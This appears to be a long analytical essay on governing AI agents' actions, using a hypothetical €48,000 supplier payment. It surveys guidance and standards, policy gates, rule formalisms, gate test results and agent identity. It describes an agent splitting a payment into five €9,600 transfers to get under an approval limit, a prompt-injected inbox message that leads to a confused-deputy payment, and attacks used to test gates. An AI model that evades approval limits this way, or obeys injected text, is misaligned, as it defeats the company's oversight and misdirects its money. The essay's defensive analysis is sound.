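The company may lose the same €48,000 in three of these cases. The definition sorts them by where the action came from, which is sensible in guidance about agents that exceed their instructions. However, a company that recorded only control incidents would miss some of its most expensive mistakes. The press release, NSA (2026), describes a control incident more loosely, as a significant action with real-world impact outside the user's intent. That would include a payment instructed by an attacker. An organisation's count of control incidents will therefore depend on which wording it adopts.

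The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they especially concern pre-release models and models with reduced safeguards. They "may also apply" to deployers. NSA encourages every organisation that uses such systems to adopt them, although it too describes them as practices for incidents during evaluation.

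Many of the technical controls would nevertheless suit the purchasing department. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that an agent have access only to what its task requires, that its instructions state the limits of the task, and that its network traffic pass through a monitored gateway. They also recommend a control policy that sets responses to defined scenarios, and infrastructure that enforces it automatically. A company could write the €10,000 rule into such a policy. But none of the technical controls has a person approve individual actions or singles out payments, or any other kind of action, for review.

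The guidance involves people mostly at a higher level. According to Johnson, it calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. It also cautions against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor the models under test. But Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading developers relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because of the volume of data.

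The practices also recommend partnerships with independent external auditors and evaluators. According to Johnson, these auditors assess a developer's controls and monitoring, which is a different job from establishing whether a particular payment was approved. Critics already complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a small group of little-known research organisations, including METR, and ask why the two companies do not hire established cybersecurity firms.

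Under the fifth practice, organisations collect, retain and analyse evidence. This practice belongs to the "respond" stage, which is natural for an incident team, but by then the team can use only what the systems happened to save. Amazon Web Services (2026) says in slides that NIST hosts that evidence nobody collected before an incident does not exist afterwards, and that customers lack AI-specific evidence such as traces of agents' decisions. A cloud company has an interest in selling more logging, but the first claim is hard to dispute. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives a minimum list of evidence that includes prompts, outputs, tool calls and queries to retrieval systems. Records of the tool calls would at least preserve the amount and account number of the €48,000 request.

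### Guidance that names actions

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, first published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, comes much closer to addressing individual actions. It advises organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, especially before sensitive actions. Possible checkpoints include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletion, behaviour that is unusual for the agent, and limits that users set for themselves.

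The €48,000 payment qualifies as an irreversible action whether or not the company has a €10,000 rule. The framework therefore establishes, at least in outline, which actions need review and when. It is much less definite about who should review them. It recommends that organisations allocate responsibility, train the people who oversee agents and check whether the oversight works, but the employee who requested the payment could apparently also approve it. For evidence, it recommends logging and closer monitoring of riskier activities, but leaves organisations to choose what to log.

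The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in spring 2026. They recommend that organisations begin with low-risk tasks, give agents no more access than they need and require human approval for high-impact actions. They say the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. If the agent decided, it could exempt a payment from human review by classifying it as routine.

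The Five Eyes guidance is mainly about security. It warns that agents' decisions can be hard to trace and recommends thorough logs, chiefly so that defenders can detect and investigate problems. An organisation could follow this advice and know exactly which account made the payment, yet be unable to show what the finance officer saw before approving it. Like Singapore's framework, the guidance is advice and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

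### Logging in the Model Context Protocol

Unlike advice, a technical standard could make every tool built to it behave the same way. For many agents that standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that the July 2026 release improved MCP by letting companies use their existing login systems to control centrally which agents may connect to which tools. But according to the article, the protocol lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging, so an organisation may discover during an incident that it cannot tell what an agent did or who authorised it.

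This claim is mostly right but somewhat broader than the specification supports. MCP's page on tools recommends that applications log tool use for audit purposes, with the same "SHOULD" it applies to the confirmation prompt. It doesn't prescribe what the log should contain or how long to keep it. MCP has also had a feature called logging that lets a tool's server send messages, each with a severity level, to the agent's software. Developers use these messages to find faults, and a server may send none. The July 2026 release deprecates the feature and refers developers to alternatives such as OpenTelemetry, an open standard for data about running software.

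The protocol now has a tracing convention that lets a call carry an identifier in a standard format, so that separate systems can recognise their parts of the same request. If the company's systems all used it, an investigator could follow the €48,000 from the model's tool call to the entry in the payment system. However, the convention is optional, and an identifier shows only which events belong together. Duraphe's complaint still holds for accountability, because the identifier does not show whether the finance officer approved the payment, under which rule, or with what information.

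### The governance-to-action closure gap

*Beyond Task Success*, by the independent researchers Christopher Koch and Joshua Wellbrock, describes the same pattern and calls it the "governance-to-action closure gap". The term refers to a mismatch between what governance documents require and the point in a system where software or a person can block, change or approve a concrete action, or later prove that it complied. In one scenario, a procurement agent reads an out-of-date supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a supplier that the company has not approved. The company has a list of approved suppliers, but nothing checks it when the agent sends the order.

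The €10,000 rule could fail in this way. It might appear in the policy manual, staff training and the documents an ISO auditor inspects, while the payment tool accepts any amount.

Koch and Wellbrock derived the gap from 15 research papers and nine documents they class as official. On 17 April 2026 they searched two research archives, a conference series, and the NIST and ISO websites with eight groups of search terms. They coded each source by hand along eight dimensions, including what it measures, where control takes place and what kind of evidence it offers. They then summarised each source, compared the strands of literature and grouped the recurring mismatches under one name. They found that evaluation research measures outcomes but seldom enforces rules, while governance frameworks set obligations without the logic to apply them during a run.

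This is a reasonable way to develop a concept, but it can't establish how common the gap is. They kept a source only if it helped answer one of four questions: what researchers measure, what obligations exist, where control applies, and what evidence later proves compliance. The four layers of their framework (evaluation, governance, orchestration and assurance) match these questions almost exactly, so the finding that the literature falls into four separate streams may partly reflect how they selected sources.

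The corpus covers official guidance less well than its count of nine documents suggests. Five are ISO standards, which the two researchers know mainly from public scope pages and summaries because the full texts are not freely available. Three come from NIST, and the ninth is Stanford University's summary of its AI Index, which is not a governance framework. The search did not cover other governments' websites, so it missed Singapore's framework, which had been public for almost three months and names actions that need approval in advance. The researchers acknowledge that their review is not exhaustive and that nobody has tested whether other people would apply their framework in the same way.

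The concept remains convincing for the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, because a reader can check it against the documents. It needs qualification for Singapore and the Five Eyes, whose guidance extends the rule to the moment before the action but does not cover the reviewer or the record. How often the gap causes harm is a separate question. The paper predicts, for instance, that companies that keep a minimum bundle of evidence for each risky action will spend less on resolving disputes, but it gives no data to support this.

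### Should a standard settle these questions?

The bodies that write standards and guidance have good reasons to leave mechanisms open. A €10,000 payment is large for a small bakery but negligible for an airline, and in a hospital the actions that most need review may involve no money at all. No general body could write one list of thresholds for all of these organizations, and the people who know a sector's risks mostly work in it.

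Agent technology also changes quickly. MCP deprecated its logging feature less than two years after the protocol appeared, so a standard that required every company to use that feature would already need revision. NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing how organisations carry out their practices.

A rule can also be too strict. In another scenario from *Beyond Task Success*, a crude rule blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one the company legitimately needs in an emergency, so the system works worse even though it looks safer.

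These arguments are strong against prescribing a mechanism, such as a particular log format or approval screen, but weaker against specifying what it must achieve. A standard could require that someone other than the requester approve any irreversible payment above the organisation's own limit before it takes effect, and that a record of the approval be kept. The bakery and the airline could set different limits and use different software. The US Market Access Rule already works roughly like this, since each broker sets its own thresholds.

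Rapid change is also a weaker reason for leaving requirements unspecified than it seems. Payment software changes every few months, but the reasons for having a second person approve large payments have hardly changed, and companies had such rules long before they had agents. A requirement that general would probably still apply after several new versions of MCP.

Leaving everything open also has drawbacks. A customer comparing two purchasing agents learns little from knowing that both suppliers follow the AI RMF, since one agent may hold every large payment for approval and the other may hold none. An investigator may be unable to combine records from different tools. And if a company can decide for itself which actions need review, it's hard to fault it for not reviewing one.

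It is probably better to leave thresholds and technology to organisations and sectors, and to fix the four answers for a short list of irreversible actions. Singapore has shown that a general framework can at least begin such a list. NIST is less likely to make such a list binding, because its centre helps industry develop voluntary standards and is also tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

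| Instrument | Which actions need review | When | By whom | What evidence remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI RMF | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Organisation defines the roles | Documents about oversight processes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Organisation assigns the roles | Event logs during use; contents largely open |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | No finished standard | No finished standard | No finished standard | No finished standard |
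| Singapore's framework | High-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions; limits that users set | Before the action | A person of the organisation's choice | Logs; contents open |
| Five Eyes guidance | High-impact actions, as the system's designers define them | Before the action | A person of the organisation's choice | Logs, mainly for security |
| October 2026 key practices | No list of actions | No set moment for single actions | Executives for pauses and restarts; outside auditors for controls | Evidence for incident response |
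| Model Context Protocol | Application decides | Optional prompt before a call | Usually the user | Optional log; contents open |

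## Reviewing an action before it is carried out

A company can require approval for payments above €10,000 even where no law or standard does. The requirement works only if something between the agent and the payment tool can hold a payment until it is approved.

In pre-execution review, software or a person decides whether to allow a proposed action before it takes effect. The decision concerns one particular action, such as the transfer of €48,000 to a certain account, and it is binding, so a refused transfer does not happen. An instruction in the agent's prompt is therefore not a review. Kaptein and colleagues point out that telling an agent never to do something without approval makes the action less likely, but nothing stops the agent if it proposes the action anyway.

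Testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards differ from review mainly in timing. Access permissions are more like review, because software also enforces them before the agent acts. But an administrator usually grants a permission once, for a whole tool. If the purchasing agent has permission to use the payment tool, it can pay a €40 bill or make a €48,000 transfer, and withdrawing the permission would stop both.

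Review also requires control over a point the action must pass through. A company that rents an agent from an outside supplier may receive only its logs, and Kaptein and colleagues note that it can then detect violations but not prevent them. But the company may still control the payment system. Forrester's *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, an analyst's article from August 2026, describes products that approve or block an agent's calls when they reach a tool, whatever the agent has planned.

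### From tool call to payment

A policy gate is software between the agent and its tools that checks each proposed action against written rules. Researchers have built several prototypes, which work in broadly similar steps.

The gate first has to intercept the tool call. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that does this with a small component inside the agent's program. The component catches each call as the model returns it, sends it to a separate server and suspends the agent until the server responds.

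Next, the gate puts the call into a standard form. A model can write the same payment in many ways, such as with the fields in a different order or an extra empty field, and a rule should treat them all alike. Faramesh, the system that Fatmi describes, converts each call to a canonical form and hashes the result, so equivalent requests get the same hash.

The gate then evaluates the rules. For the €48,000 payment, it compares the amount with €10,000 and checks for a recorded approval from the finance officer. It may also check whether the supplier is on the company's approved list. These checks depend on the records available to the gate, and the rules alone cannot prove that those records are true.

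The evaluation ends in one of four verdicts:

- Allow: a €40 bill from a long-standing supplier goes to the payment tool unchanged.
- Block: the gate refuses a payment to a company that is not on the approved list and returns the reason to the agent.
- Narrow: the gate replaces the call with a more limited one, such as saving a payment as a draft.
- Escalate: the gate holds the €48,000 payment and asks the finance officer.

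Most prototypes offer only some of these options. The gate built by Yuan and colleagues returns "allow", "block" or "pending", and a person decides the pending calls. The gate in *AgentTrust* (2026) suggests a safer alternative when it blocks a call. Narrowing a payment needs care, since cutting a transfer from €48,000 to €10,000 would stay within the limit but underpay the supplier by €38,000.

Escalation takes time, and the prototypes handle the delay differently. Yuan and colleagues' software waits five minutes for an answer, which suits a developer at a screen better than a finance officer in a meeting. Kaptein and colleagues propose that the gate save the state of the run and resume it when the answer arrives.

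Finally, the action that runs should be the same one the gate reviewed. In Faramesh, a tool accepts a call only with a signed permit, which contains a hash of the call, the version of the rules and a hash of the system state behind the decision. If someone altered a call after the officer approved it, the call would no longer match its permit and the payment tool would reject it.

Fatmi, like Kaptein and colleagues, wants the gate to "fail closed", meaning that no action goes through if a rule is missing or the gate does not respond. Fatmi's prototype denied or deferred all 200 actions in a test with timeouts and an emergency stop. But if the gate goes down, it also stops every legitimate invoice, so the company needs a backup system.

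Fatmi describes the boundary as impossible to bypass, which holds only if the deployer makes sure every route to the payment tool leads through the gate. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this condition in their own design, calling it an architectural assumption.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

For a simple approval rule, the gate needs little more than the payment call and the record of approvals. Other rules depend on what the agent has already done. In *Sapien*, a system developed mainly at Google, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice from Acme. Their rule requires the agent to read the list of invoices first, fixes Acme as the payee and accepts only an amount that appears in the list. Nobody can write the correct amount into the rule beforehand because it becomes known only during the run.

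Kaptein and colleagues put the general idea as a function. Each rule has the form

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

where

- A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner;
- P is the path, meaning the steps completed so far with their inputs and outputs;
- s is the proposed next action, whose result nobody knows yet;
- Σ (sigma) is the state of the organisation, such as which data its other agents have accessed.

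The value of the function is the probability that carrying out s would break the rule. For most practical rules, it is either 0 or 1. An ordinary access permission is the special case that ignores P, Σ and the arguments of the call. Its value is 0 if the tool is on the agent's list of permitted tools and 1 otherwise.

Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision from the same inputs. The gate can keep a few running values for each task, such as the number of steps so far and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole path at every step.

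If several rules apply to an action, the gate combines their values into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

With ten rules that each give 0.05, v is about 0.40, so the gate might stop an action that none of the rules would have stopped alone. The paper calls v the probability of at least one violation, which is correct only if the violations are independent, and violations of rules about the same payment rarely are. In the software from Kyvvu, the three researchers' own company, the values are also not yet probabilities but severity scores that nobody has calibrated against actual violations. These problems don't affect a yes-or-no rule like the €10,000 limit, because a single value of 1 makes v equal to 1.

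### Five payments of €9,600

Suppose the purchasing agent proposes five transfers of €9,600 for the same invoice instead of one of €48,000. It may do this without trying to avoid the finance officer, since agents sometimes improvise when something blocks their task, and smaller transfers may have worked before. Forrester uses a nearly identical case, a $5,000 payment in five parts under a $1,000 cap, to test whether a company's controls preserve the purpose of its policy.

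The result depends on which figure the gate compares with €10,000.

| Figure the gate checks | Value at the first transfer | Value at the second transfer | Money paid before the officer is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of this transfer | €9,600 | €9,600 | €48,000 |
| Running total for the invoice | €9,600 | €19,200 | €9,600 |
| Full amount of the invoice | €48,000 | €48,000 | €0 |

Checking the running total is an obvious fix, but it still lets €9,600 go to a day-old account. Checking the full invoice amount works better here, but it would not catch the agent paying a €9,800 invoice twice by mistake, because the invoice amount would be below the limit both times.

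A rule that covers both cases uses all the function's inputs except the agent's identity. Let I be the invoice amount, T the total the company has already paid on it, and a the amount of the proposed transfer. Then π = 1 if the larger of I and T + a exceeds €10,000 and the finance officer has not approved the invoice, and π = 0 otherwise. The gate takes I from the path, because the agent's first call read the invoice, and a from the proposed action. It takes T from the organisation's state, because another agent or an employee may have paid part of the invoice last week.

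The gate escalates the first of the five transfers because I is €48,000. For the duplicate, it escalates the second payment, when T + a is €19,600.

Forrester reports a simpler solution from process software vendors, who tie each payment to the invoice number and allow only one payment per number. This would stop all but the first of the five transfers. It would stop all five if the payment also had to match the invoice amount.

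Stricter rules also catch some legitimate business. A supplier may have agreed to take €48,000 in five monthly instalments, and the officer should then be able to approve the invoice once rather than five times. Another supplier may send five invoices of €9,600 for five separate deliveries. The rule above would let those through, but a rule based on each supplier's monthly total would not. The company's written policy covers "any payment above €10,000" and does not settle which rule is right, so whoever writes the rule for the gate has to decide whether "payment" means a transfer, an invoice or a month's business with one supplier.

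The total T also has to be current. Kyvvu's software shares information between agents with a slight delay, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once. For payments, the gate should add each amount to T when it allows the transfer, without waiting for the bank's confirmation.

There is still little evidence on how well such rules work. *AgentTrust* includes detectors for seven multi-step patterns, but its test suites evaluate one call at a time, so they cannot measure what those detectors contribute. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then examined whether the rules would permit any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. On 212 cases based on Toolathlon, a collection of long office tasks, their rules prevented 64.6% of the attacks, compared with 32.4% for a plain list of permitted tools.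 On 949 cases with shorter tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, their rules prevented 93–95% and the plain list 83–87%, depending on the model.

Rules that use earlier steps did better in the comparison, but their use of earlier steps may not be the only reason. The Sapien rules also restrict the arguments of each call, which a plain list of tools does not. In addition, a language model writes the Sapien rules for each task from the user's request, so the results are weak evidence of how well a fixed company rule written by a person would work.

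### Which rules belong at the gate

Some requirements cannot work at the gate, however carefully someone writes them. The placement test in *Beyond Task Success* sorts requirements with four yes-or-no questions:

- Observable (O): is the relevant event visible before or at the moment of action?
- Decidable (D): is the rule clear enough for software to apply it?
- Timely (T): can intervention come early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
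- Attestable (A): if enforcement is imperfect, can someone still reconstruct the evidence afterwards?

The answers for a requirement r go into two formulas, in which ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇐ means "if":

runtime candidate(r) ⇐ O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r)

assurance-first(r) ⇐ A(r) ∧ ¬(O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r))

A requirement may be suitable for review before execution if the relevant event can be observed, compliance with the rule can be determined, and there is still time to intervene. If any of these conditions is not met but the evidence survives, the requirement should be checked mainly in a later audit.

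The €10,000 rule passes easily because it is observable and timely, and comparing an amount with a limit takes no judgement. The gate can also store the approval, which makes the rule attestable, although the first formula does not require attestability.

Suppose the agent must rank suppliers fairly. The gate can observe a ranking, and there is usually time to hold it back. But software cannot decide whether the ranking is fair, because purchasing managers may reasonably disagree about whether fairness allows a bonus for local firms or for a good delivery record. If the company keeps the rankings and the quotes behind them, an auditor can examine a year's worth together. The second formula therefore assigns the rule to audit. The paper's procurement example adds human judgement, which seems right, because an auditor also needs somebody to define "fair".

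The formulas give only two outcomes, whereas the paper's discussion distinguishes four classes, including requirements that depend on human judgement and those that only the design of the system can meet. Each answer is also a yes or a no "for the deployment context", and most disagreements will probably be about which answer is right in that context.

Whether a rule can be enforced before an action is carried out depends on the data available to the gate as well as on the rule. A gate that reads only single calls cannot detect a split payment, so the company can look for splits only in an audit. If the gate also has the invoice amount and the running total, it may be able to enforce the rule. A company whose gate cannot detect a violation should therefore check whether a better connection to its accounting system would supply the missing data before it rules out enforcement at the gate.

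For requirements that fail on decidability or timeliness, the paper's advice is to move them elsewhere instead of forcing them into the gate.

### Two ways of expressing rules

Fatmi's Faramesh and the system in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) both enforce rules outside the language model, but they focus on different parts of the problem.

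Faramesh treats a decision as a function of the canonical action, the policy and the system's current state. It focuses on reliable execution, and Fatmi explicitly leaves aside whether the agent's intention was correct. It does not prescribe a policy language. In one test, 64 parallel processes submitted the same request a million times, and the action never ran twice. This would keep a repeated request from paying an invoice twice. All the measurements come from a single computer, where the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds.

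Joshi and colleagues concentrate on the language. Deontic logic is the logic of duty and permission, and their policies contain four kinds of statement: permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. A further statement can give one rule priority over another. The company's payment policy could look like this:

1. The purchasing agent may not pay more than €10,000 (prohibition).
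2. It may do so with an approval issued by the finance office (permission), and this permission has priority over the prohibition.
3. After paying into a recently changed account, it must notify the treasurer the same day (obligation).
4. It need not do so if the payee is one of the company's own subsidiaries (dispensation).

In a financial example from Joshi and colleagues, a payments agent may not make high-value payments without treasury approval, and an approved payment can create a duty to file a report with the authorities. According to the researchers, widely used policy languages such as Rego and Cedar can express permissions and prohibitions but have no built-in way to express obligations, such as this reporting duty, or dispensations. They also argue that writing the payment limit into a governed policy counters a common failure, in which staff gradually raise an agent's limits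 until nobody can say who decided to give it so much authority.

The obligation in the third statement cannot stop a payment, because it arises only once the gate has permitted the payment. The system tracks the deadline and raises an alarm if the agent has not notified the treasurer, but the money has gone by then. If the treasurer's knowledge matters to the decision, the company should make the notice a condition of the payment.

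Joshi and colleagues have a working prototype that returns a decision in under 10 milliseconds on one machine. It only simulates the cryptographic check of an approval, and they have not measured how often it reaches the right decision. They acknowledge that writing such policies takes expertise in both governance and logic. That effort would be hard to justify for a single €10,000 limit, but easier to justify when head office, a subsidiary and a regulator have all issued rules about the same payment.

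### What the Aegis test supports

Yuan and colleagues measured the decisions made by their gate, Aegis, which extracts all the text from a call's arguments, searches it for 22 suspicious patterns and then applies the company's own policies. They tested it on 48 attacks they assembled from published techniques, mostly attempts to insert harmful database or system commands or to manipulate the model's instructions. Aegis blocked all 48. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries that resembled one of the attack patterns. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. Users would be unlikely to notice the delay, since a language model typically takes at least a second to respond.

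A perfect score on 48 cases is compatible with a gate that misses some attacks. If p is the true share of attacks that Aegis misses, the chance that it blocks 48 in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁸. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.06

The test therefore supports a miss rate of at most about 6%, with 95% confidence. Yuan and colleagues would need 299 attacks with no misses to bring that bound below 1%.

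The researchers selected known techniques for the 48 attacks and wrote the patterns that detect them, so the attacks do not resemble a random sample of those that Aegis will face. Even the 6% therefore does not apply, because it assumes such a sample. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the gate may miss new variants. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) cite the same results in *Auditable Agents* as evidence that such gates are feasible, but concede that the results come from their own tool and a small test.

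The bound does not apply to the purchasing case because none of the attack categories covers unapproved payments. A transfer of €48,000 to a new account contains no suspicious text, so Aegis could catch it only through a policy the company had written. The test did not measure how well companies write such policies.

The false-positive rate also has a margin of error, from about 0.4% to 2.6%. How much the rate matters in practice depends on how rare harmful calls are. If one call in 1,000 is harmful and Aegis catches it, the gate will also stop about 12 harmless ones, each of which takes up somebody's time.

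Other tests show that catching more attacks can mean stopping more legitimate work. With its default settings, the gate in *Parallax* (2026) blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest settings blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the legitimate actions. A purchasing department would probably turn off a gate that blocked about a third of its legitimate invoices.

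### Autonomy, incomplete rules and audit

A gate at the payment tool leaves an agent free to decide how it reads invoices, compares orders and prepares a transfer. It still seems to take away some of the benefit of agents, which companies buy so that people do not have to plan and approve every step. Forrester raises this objection against products that move all planning into a central control system, and its analyst calls an agent that cannot plan "a glorified function call". This is a good argument against controlling an agent's whole plan, which a gate on one tool does not do.

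The measured losses in task completion are also modest. With the Sapien rules in force, agents completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without them. On the long Toolathlon tasks, their success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's, although the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548. On AgentDojo, however, most refusals blocked actions that change something, which the agent had no other way to carry out, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed.

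Kaptein and colleagues include this trade-off in their definition of a good gate, which should maximise useful work while keeping expected violations within a set limit. If the aim were only to avoid violations, a gate that blocked everything would be perfect. In the purchasing case, almost all of the delay comes from waiting for the finance officer, which the company accepted when it wrote the €10,000 rule. Letting the agent skip the officer would save time only by dropping that rule.

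The incompleteness of rules is a harder problem. *AgentBouncer* (2026) reports that the fixed rules of an earlier system, AgentSpec, both missed attacks and blocked legitimate work. Of the attacks that the Sapien rules failed to prevent, more than 80% depended on the meaning of a text, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, which no fixed rule can determine. Some prototypes pass such questions to a second language model. This lets them handle more cases but reintroduces the risk of misjudgement. The three attacks that *Parallax* missed all involved ambiguous actions that its evaluator had wrongly judged harmless.

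One partial remedy is to reverse the default, so that the gate stops any consequential action that no rule expressly permits. A gap in the rules then causes a delay instead of a loss. This works for payments, because a company can list the conditions under which it pays. It works less well for a coding agent that runs thousands of different commands, although mistakes may also do less harm there. In tests of *AgentBouncer*, which checks the operations that a command triggers inside the computer, 3.42% of harmless tool calls had at least one operation wrongly blocked, but only 0.25% failed as a result, because the tools could usually recover.

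Companies can also find some gaps in a rule before they enforce it. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule in a mode that records what it would have stopped without stopping anything. Testing the split-payment rule on a month of past invoices, for example, would quickly show whether it catches ordinary instalments. But such testing would not enable the gate to judge whether a purchase was sensible.

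A third objection is that effort is better spent on audit than on blocking. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without evidence auditors can rely on, and a gate alone does leave much unexplained. Someone may want to know why an action was refused, and an allowed payment can still turn out to be wrong. Audit also covers the requirements that fail the placement test, such as fair treatment of suppliers.

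Nian and colleagues consider a gate one of the main ways to produce good evidence, because it operates when the action happens and can record the call, the rule and the verdict together. They do not conclude that companies should audit instead of blocking. It may be reasonable to let an agent take actions that the company can easily reverse, and to check a sample later. For the €48,000 transfer, an excellent audit might establish within a day that nobody approved it, but the company would still have to ask the recipient's bank to return the money.

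## Proving authority and facts before an action is allowed

The gate in the purchasing case holds the €48,000 payment because it exceeds €10,000. Before anyone releases it, they need to know whether the agent has valid authority for this payment and whether the facts that would justify it are true, in particular that the goods arrived and that the new account belongs to the supplier. The tool call alone can't establish the agent's authority or these facts.

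Whether an agent has authority to act and whether the facts justify the action are separate questions. An agent may be authorised to pay for goods that never arrived, or may lack authority to pay money the company does owe. The evidence also comes from different places, since warehouse staff can confirm a delivery but don't decide who may spend the company's money.

### Identifying the agent

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, distinguishes authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the rules allow it. For example, a payment system may be able to verify a purchasing agent's identity but not whether the agent is allowed to pay a particular invoice.

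Companies have long given identities to software as well as people. A program that backs up a database every night, for example, has its own account, and an administrator can work out in advance what access it needs because its task doesn't change. An agent's access needs are harder to predict because it chooses its tools during the run, may start other agents that exist for only a few minutes, and gains new abilities whenever someone connects another tool. Surapani and colleagues therefore want an identity record to cover the particular running copy of the agent, the organisation that operates it, the person or process that authorised the task, the available tools, and the scope and duration of the permission.

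The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), an industry proposal, would tie a short-lived identity to claims that others can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Software would recheck the identity and the claims at every critical operation. If the purchasing agent's supplier replaced the model, the agent could no longer pay invoices under its old identity. The check only shows which software is running, so a verified agent could still request an incorrect payment.

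There is no settled standard for any of this. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should stay fixed or depend on its task. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST then began a series of blog posts on the subject, which continued in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The project does not aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, although later stages may, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. For now, it would not cover an unknown supplier's agent that sends the company an invoice.

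### Borrowed credentials

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's login. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes this as a common pattern. Running an agent on an employee's computer under that employee's account has much the same effect, even if nobody gives it a password.

An agent that logs in as an employee breaks the delegation chain, the sequence from a person through one or more agents and tools by which authority reaches an action. In the purchasing case, the chain should run from the employee to the agent and from the agent to the payment tool. Instead, the payment system records a payment by the employee, and nobody can later separate the payments she made from those the agent made in her name. The agent also receives all her permissions, including those unrelated to the invoice, and the company cannot withdraw the agent's access without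 locking her out too.

Giving the agent the finance officer's login would be worse. The €10,000 rule works because one party requests a payment and another approves it. With the officer's credentials, the agent could enter the approval itself, and the gate would accept it as valid. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on official guidance about agents, describes a similar scenario in which a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments and looks legitimate in the audit logs.

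NIST recommends that every agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The record would then show that the purchasing agent acted on behalf of the employee. Many agents carry an API key, which is a fixed secret string, or a bearer token, which may limit what its holder can do. Both work for anyone who has them, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. With a proof-of-possession token, the caller must also prove control of a secret key, so a copied token is useless by itself. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

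None of this helps with agents that the company doesn't know about. Surapani and colleagues call these shadow agents and note that the systems they access may receive only a generic key. They add that a heavy registration process drives people to create more shadow agents. If a purchasing department has to wait six weeks for its agent's identity, it will probably use somebody's password in the meantime.

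### Authority for one payment

Giving an agent its own identity does not determine what it may do. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for letting one application act on a person's behalf in another, expresses permissions as "scopes". Surapani and colleagues give the example of a scope that allows sending email but doesn't specify the recipient or the task. A payment scope would be just as broad. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can describe a single transaction in detail, and NIST lists it among the standards that could give agents narrower permissions.

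Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization envelope" for a structured statement of the operations, objects, recipients, time window and further delegation that a task allows. For the invoice, an envelope might let the agent read three records and propose one payment of up to €48,000 to this supplier before six o'clock. But the employee only asked the agent to "deal with" the invoice, which could mean checking it, paying it or querying it. Turning such a request into an envelope is still an open problem.

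When an agent passes part of a task to another agent, the permission should shrink or at most stay the same. Security researchers call this attenuation. If S₀ is the set of things the employee may do, S₁ what she delegates to the purchasing agent and S₂ what that agent delegates to a payment agent, then

S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀

where ⊆ means that the set on the left contains nothing that is missing from the set on the right.

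The survey includes a case in which this fails. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent but omits the restriction that the task is read-only. Every login is genuine, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. This is a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its legitimate power for someone who has no right to it. If the agent had included the read-only restriction, S₂ would have contained no permission to pay, and a gate that checked S₂ could have refused the payment.

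The employee may not release a payment above €10,000 without approval, so attenuation prevents her from delegating the power to release the €48,000. Her chain gives the agent at most the right to propose the payment. The authority to release it has to come from the finance officer through a second chain, which meets the first at the payment tool. Surapani and colleagues allow for this by noting that delegation may branch and merge. A gate that only checked whether the agent's authority led back to some human would let the payment through on the employee's delegation alone.

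An agent's authority should also end when its task does. A token that stays valid after the task is complete is one form of what the survey calls authorization decay. If an agent pays an invoice at ten in the morning with a permission that lasts all day, it can still make payments for the rest of the day without a task that requires them. Limiting the permission to one use would solve this better than shortening its expiry.

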